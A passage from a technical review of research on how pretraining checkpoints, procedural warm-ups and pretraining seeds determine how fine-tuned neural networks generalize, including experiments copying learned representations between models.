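Scale accounts for about 7% of the gain on looking up values and on addition, but 72% on sorting, which the networks already did fairly well from a random start. The share due to scale therefore depends heavily on the task, as it did for medical images. The reversed-addition scores varied too much between runs to divide up the gain, with standard deviations of 23 points for both the random start and the shuffled weights.

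Procedural pretraining can also hurt performance. A network pretrained to merge two sequences without duplicates sorted numbers with 16.9% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for a network that started from random weights. Pretraining can evidently leave a network with structure that interferes with a new task.

Jiang and colleagues also used procedural data as a brief warm-up before ordinary pretraining. After training on 82 million procedural tokens, a model with 1.3 billion weights matched the usual performance with 66% as much web text, or 75% as much code. Wu and colleagues had found no such savings, but they used synthetic data in place of natural text rather than before it. The larger experiments by Jiang and colleagues did not include the shuffled-weight control, so better-scaled weights could explain some of the savings.

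### Stacks and queues

A warm-up can also improve a particular skill without making the model better at predicting text. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 135 and 360 million weights to track the contents of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. They then pretrained the models on educational web text, with the stack data adding only about 1% to the total, and fine-tuned them on questions that take several steps to answer.

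On the hardest set of questions, the warm-up raised the smaller model's score by 3.9 points out of 100. It helped on questions where each step depends on the last, but not consistently on questions that compare separate facts. The smaller model predicted ordinary text about as well with the warm-up as without it, while the larger model did slightly worse with it. The models with and without the warm-up saw the same amount of natural text, so content can't explain the difference.

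The researchers also replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed. After the instructions "add A, add B, remove, add C", a stack contains A and C, while a queue contains B and C. The inputs were identical, and only the rule for the answer changed. Yet models warmed up on queues did worse on the questions than models with no warm-up. Low-level statistics can hardly explain this result, because they are nearly the same in both datasets.

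Shinnick and colleagues tested the effect of weight scale in a four-layer model on an artificial task that involves following a chain of links. Models that started from shuffled weights, or from random weights with matching means and variances, did somewhat better than models with an ordinary random start. They still fell far short of the nearly perfect accuracy reached with the intact weights, especially on longer chains. The researchers did not repeat this control on the real questions.

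Stack training helped most before any natural text, helped less when inserted partway through pretraining, and gave no average improvement at the end. If it had only taught the model a separate skill, late training should have worked too, unless it also damaged what the model had learned from text. Shinnick and colleagues think early training changes how the model learns everything that follows. The advantage remained after 2.7 billion tokens of ordinary text.

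## What in the checkpoint decides how a fine-tuned model generalizes?

The representations a model forms in pretraining seem to matter most, though the best evidence comes from very small models. Yang and Park (November 2026) found that models with nearly equal pretraining losses could generalize very differently after the same fine-tuning. Copying one model's representations into another transferred part of the benefit. Earlier work on image classifiers looked at which layers and which stage of pretraining matter, but its evidence is less direct.

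### Putting one layer back

To test how much each layer's training mattered, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers from scratch, then reset one layer at a time to its initial random weights. In simple networks, resetting the first layer ruined the classifier, while resetting later ones often did no harm. In residual networks, layers that were sensitive to resetting appeared at many depths. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not predict how sensitive it was.

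Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, turned this test into a measure. A module is roughly one layer. They move its weights along the straight line back toward their starting values, add random noise, and leave the other layers as trained. The module's criticality is

minimum over α and σ of α²D² / σ²,

where D is the distance the module moved in training, α is the share of that move it keeps, and σ is the amount of noise. The minimum covers only combinations that keep the average training error below a chosen limit. A module has low criticality if it can go most of the way back and still tolerate a lot of noise.

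For example, suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10. One can keep 20% of its move and tolerate noise of 0.1, so its criticality is 0.04 × 100 / 0.01 = 400. The other must keep 90% and tolerates noise of 0.05, so its criticality is 0.81 × 100 / 0.0025 = 32,400. Chatterji and colleagues added up the criticality of all modules and found that the total was better than earlier measures at ranking network designs by how well they generalize.

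Neyshabur and colleagues applied a version of this measure to fine-tuning, with the pretrained weights as the starting values. On chest X-rays, modules closer to the output were generally more critical, although the first layer was also critical. The researchers conclude that early layers hold general features that fine-tuning can reuse, while later layers specialize in the new task.

Similarity to the checkpoint also depends on the task. CKA between the checkpoint and a model fine-tuned on X-rays fell from 0.62 in the initial layer to 0.05 in layer 4. For a model fine-tuned on clip art, it fell from 0.33 to 0.15 by layer 3, then rose to 0.50 in layer 4. Clip art shows many of the same objects as ImageNet's photographs, so the last layers may have needed to change less.

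A layer can tolerate a reset without holding reusable features. Zhang and colleagues reset many of the later layers they tested to random weights without harm, and those weights encoded nothing about images.

The link between criticality and generalization is also less certain for fine-tuned networks. Neyshabur and colleagues say that the original proof still applies because it does not depend on the starting point. But to get a bound for the trained network itself, Chatterji and colleagues assumed that moving back toward the starting weights never improves test accuracy, and they conjectured this only for random starting weights. The assumption fails for the CLIP mixtures, where moving partway back to the pretrained weights raised ImageNet accuracy.

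### How early the benefit appears

Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from checkpoints saved after successive passes through ImageNet. The gain in training speed and the final accuracy on sketches both leveled off at around checkpoint 10. On photographs and clip art, final accuracy kept rising until about checkpoint 60.

ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a checkpoint would work for fine-tuning. Accuracy jumped at passes 30 and 60, when the learning rate dropped, but fine-tuning from checkpoint 31 worked about as well as from checkpoint 29. The clearest gains on photographs and clip art came from checkpoints late in the periods before those jumps, when accuracy was nearly flat. Pretraining was apparently still improving the weights for later tasks while ImageNet accuracy barely changed.

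The researchers infer that pretraining enters its final basin at some point, that fine-tuned models stay in that basin, and that this explains why the benefits level off. But speed leveled off at around checkpoint 10, while accuracy on two of the tasks leveled off only at around checkpoint 60, so the curves do not show a single moment of entry. Steadily improving features could produce the same curves without any change of basin.

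Measuring the loss barriers between models fine-tuned from early and late checkpoints would test the idea, but the paper does not report these measurements for the early ones. Later results from Kwok and colleagues only partly support the idea. Fine-tuning from a very early checkpoint was unstable, as the idea predicts, but stability in ordinary training grew gradually.

According to the paper, one can fine-tune from an earlier checkpoint without losing accuracy, but how much earlier depends on the task.

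### Moving a fine-tuned model to another checkpoint

If the checkpoint matters for generalization, the same fine-tuning should give better results when applied to a better checkpoint. Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, provides a test. The method takes the change in weights from fine-tuning one checkpoint and adds it to another:

moved model = new checkpoint + reordered (fine-tuned model − old checkpoint).

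The reordering matches up the two networks' neurons. To find it, the method takes up to 40 small steps along the line from the old checkpoint to its fine-tuned version, and corresponding steps from the new checkpoint. At each step, it calculates how training would change both networks' weights, then picks the neuron order that makes these changes most alike. This requires a few dozen gradient calculations and no training.

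Transferring the change from one pretrained image classifier to another always failed without reordering. With reordering, accuracy rose for about the first half of the steps and then fell, so Chijiwa stopped at the peak. After further fine-tuning, the model with the transferred change lay in nearly the same basin as a model fine-tuned directly from the new checkpoint.

In the test of generalization, the old checkpoint had been pretrained on 10% of ImageNet and scored about 50% on ImageNet, while the new one had been pretrained on the full dataset and scored about 72%. The moved model generalized like models from the new checkpoint, even though its fine-tuning had started from the old one.

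The result supports the idea that the checkpoint matters more than the fine-tuning run. But generalization here means accuracy on new images of the same kind, so the experiment does not show whether a fine-tuned model inherits the checkpoint's rule for unusual inputs. The two checkpoints also differed greatly in quality, so a stricter test would compare checkpoints that look equally good.

### 278 versions of the same pretraining

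Yang and Park ran that stricter test in an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The training data identified each city only by a code, in statements such as the distance between two cities, and never gave its coordinates. To do well on all seven kinds of statement, a model had to learn something like a map. The researchers pretrained a six-layer transformer this way 278 times, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

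Fine-tuning then taught each model a new task. Given four cities, the model had to find the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth, to within 10 degrees. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups, so the model needed a map that placed the groups correctly relative to each other.

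The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.10. Yang and Park count a model as generalizing only if it scores above 0.205, just above the best score among models whose pretraining never related the two groups. Of the 278 models, 216 failed to generalize, and only 15 reached 0.30. Most of them still learned the task on familiar combinations, with a median accuracy of 0.89.

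These scores are somewhat inflated because each is the highest a run reached at any point in fine-tuning, and finding that point requires the out-of-distribution answers. Two models that peaked at 0.30 or more finished at 0.25 to 0.27.

Pretraining loss explained only about 17% of the variation in generalization. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, just 2 were among the best 15. In a stricter check, each of 266 runs was fine-tuned from the point where it first reached a shared loss value. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated at 0.84 with those from the final checkpoints. Most of the differences in generalization had therefore formed before pretraining ended.

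The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except in borderline models. One of these scored from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the fine-tuning seed. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation.

Neither the starting weights nor the data order alone explained a good result. Yang and Park took ten runs, paired each run's starting weights with the data orders of the other nine, and pretrained all 90 new combinations. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights. They ran each combination only once, so the effect of any particular pairing is uncertain.

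### Giving a model a better map

To test whether the map determines generalization, Yang and Park first gave the model the true map. Throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, they converted each city's coordinates into a vector and added it to the network's activations. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement depended on the correct geometry. Because the model also received the coordinates during the test, the result shows what a correct map makes possible, but not that ordinary pretraining can produce one.

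Next, they copied a learned map from one of the best models, the teacher, into poor ones. They continued a poor model's pretraining on ordinary data, with a penalty on the squared difference between its fifth-layer activations and the teacher's, and kept the penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same models to reproduce the teacher's outputs instead. The table shows accuracy on the mixed questions.

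| Method | Poor model A | Poor model B | Model pretrained with the groups apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying its representation before fine-tuning only | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 | – |
| Copying its representation before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Copying the teacher's outputs did not help the two poor models, although it raised their agreement with the teacher on next characters from 81% to 83% or 84%. Apparently, models with differently arranged maps can give similar answers to the pretraining questions, so imitating the answers does not force a model to adopt the teacher's map.

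The results also suggest that the checkpoint doesn't decide everything. Copying the representation only before fine-tuning produced small gains, and one model lost much of its gain as fine-tuning continued. Most of the benefit required the teacher's guidance during fine-tuning as well. Even then, the poor models stayed well below their teacher, which scored at least 0.40.

The last column of the table covers models pretrained without any statements relating a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. All 30 fine-tuning runs from these models failed to generalize. Adding the missing statements after pretraining did not help in any of 25 further runs, but copying the representation of a teacher trained on both groups together did help. It was therefore very hard to join two separately formed maps through ordinary training.

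### Smaller changes and better generalization

Models that generalized better tended to have changed their weights less during fine-tuning (the correlation between weight change and generalization was −0.40 across 276 runs). The difference was in the layers up to the fifth, where the better models changed 5% to 15% less than typical ones. The last layer and the output changed by similar amounts in good and poor models.

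Yang and Park propose that a model with a good map can use it to learn the new task, while a model with a poor map reshapes its map to fit the training examples. To test this, they added a penalty that slows changes to the model's fifth-layer activations. Under ordinary fine-tuning, most models had learned the familiar combinations well. With the penalty, accuracy on those combinations ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and the models that still learned them tended to be the ones that generalized.

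Keeping the changes small is not enough by itself. In a separate test on four models, a penalty that held activations near their pretrained values raised the scores of two models to between 0.30 and 0.40 but left the two poor ones near chance.

The researchers could not identify what makes a map good. Simple measures of its geometry barely correlated with later generalization. The best predictor was how well a linear formula could predict the new task's answer from the activations before fine-tuning, but the top tenth of models by this measure included only 7 of the best 15.

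### From artificial cities to language models

*The MultiBERTs* (2021), which studied BERT models pretrained with different seeds, gave early evidence that the pretraining seed matters in real language models. One test measured gender bias in how fine-tuned models decide which person a pronoun refers to. Average bias scores varied across pretraining seeds with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with about 0.05 expected if the seed made no difference.

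*PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pretraining seeds for each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, and reports that language modeling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Yang and Park fine-tuned the versions with 160 and 410 million weights on facts about invented people. The training text stated which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. It also included questions about which country the person lived in for 240 of the 400 people. The test used the same question for the other 160, so the model had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

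Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the ten larger ones, with chance at 0.05. This comparison used one fine-tuning run per model, so the ranges may partly reflect the fine-tuning seed.

Copying representations helped here too. In the worst of the smaller models, copying a stronger model's tenth layer (of 12) raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that held the model close to its own earlier activations reached only 0.26. In two weak larger models, copying layer 20 or 22 (of 24) raised one model's accuracy from 0.28 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and the other's from 0.37 to between 0.48 and 0.55. Copying the outputs made little difference, as before.

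The benefit depended on which layer was copied. Copying layer 2 of the smaller model gave no benefit beyond the control. Early attempts with layers 8 and 12 of the larger model also failed, though they used a heavier penalty. Neyshabur and colleagues had located reusable features near the input. The findings need not conflict, because Neyshabur and colleagues measured which layers fine-tuning had to change, while Yang and Park measured which layers' representations improved generalization when copied.

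Yang and Park chose one of the two larger teachers because it did best when a penalty slowed changes to its representations. Under ordinary fine-tuning, it had scored 0.30, as low as the worst model. A checkpoint can therefore hold a useful representation that ordinary fine-tuning does not use.

It is unclear whether these differences persist in much larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights. During training, models that differed only in their seed first became more alike, then less alike as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. Seeds might therefore matter less at larger scales. But the study compared outputs, and Yang and Park's models differed in what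 fine-tuning could teach them even though their outputs were similar.

### The checkpoint as a prior over basins

Juneja and colleagues describe the effect of pretraining differently. In their view, a checkpoint sets a prior over ways of generalizing, which means that it makes fine-tuning more likely to end in some basins than in others. Random starting weights spread the probability over many basins. The image classifiers of 2020 seemed to favor a single basin, and BERT a small set of them. One can write this as

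P(rule | checkpoint) = sum over basins of P(basin | checkpoint) × P(rule | basin, checkpoint).

Judging from the 100 runs, BERT fine-tuned on MNLI has about an 88% chance of ending up in the larger basin and a 12% chance of ending up in the smaller one. How a model generalizes within a given basin is harder to estimate, because models in the larger basin varied widely in how they handled word order.

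Gan and Isola also treat a checkpoint as a distribution, but over the networks reached by adding random noise to its weights rather than by fine-tuning. In one experiment, they pretrained a small network to continue many kinds of curve, such as waves and straight lines, and noisy copies of it continued a new line in many different ways. When they pretrained the network only on straight lines, the copies all continued the new line almost identically. Varied pretraining data may therefore leave more kinds of behavior close to the checkpoint, though fine-tuning won't necessarily reach them.

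The basin account and Yang and Park's account agree that the checkpoint limits how a fine-tuned model is likely to generalize, and that good performance on ordinary data does not reveal those limits. Both also allow that the fine-tuning seed can matter, as it did for BERT and for Yang and Park's borderline models.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about repeated fine-tuning. If fine-tuning from a checkpoint has some chance of reaching a better basin, trying enough seeds should eventually reach it. If the checkpoint's representation is the obstacle, new seeds should help only borderline models. BERT shows signs of both. Its accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects depended heavily on the seed, but every run failed on passive premises.

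The basin account also predicts that when two models from one checkpoint generalize very differently, they will often have a barrier between them. Yang and Park's account does not predict this, and they did not measure barriers. A barrier between models from different pretraining seeds would be weak evidence either way, because their neurons are in different orders. Training BERT's output layer first nearly removed the separate basins but hardly changed how the models handled word overlap, which fits the representation account somewhat better.

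Researchers could compare the two accounts by fine-tuning each of the MultiBERTs many times on MNLI, then measuring the barriers between each checkpoint's runs and the runs' HANS scores. If basins matter most, the checkpoints should differ mainly in how many of their runs end in each basin. If representations matter most, scores should differ even between checkpoints whose runs all end in a single basin. Copying a representation from one checkpoint to another would then show whether that representation changes the basins, the scores or both.
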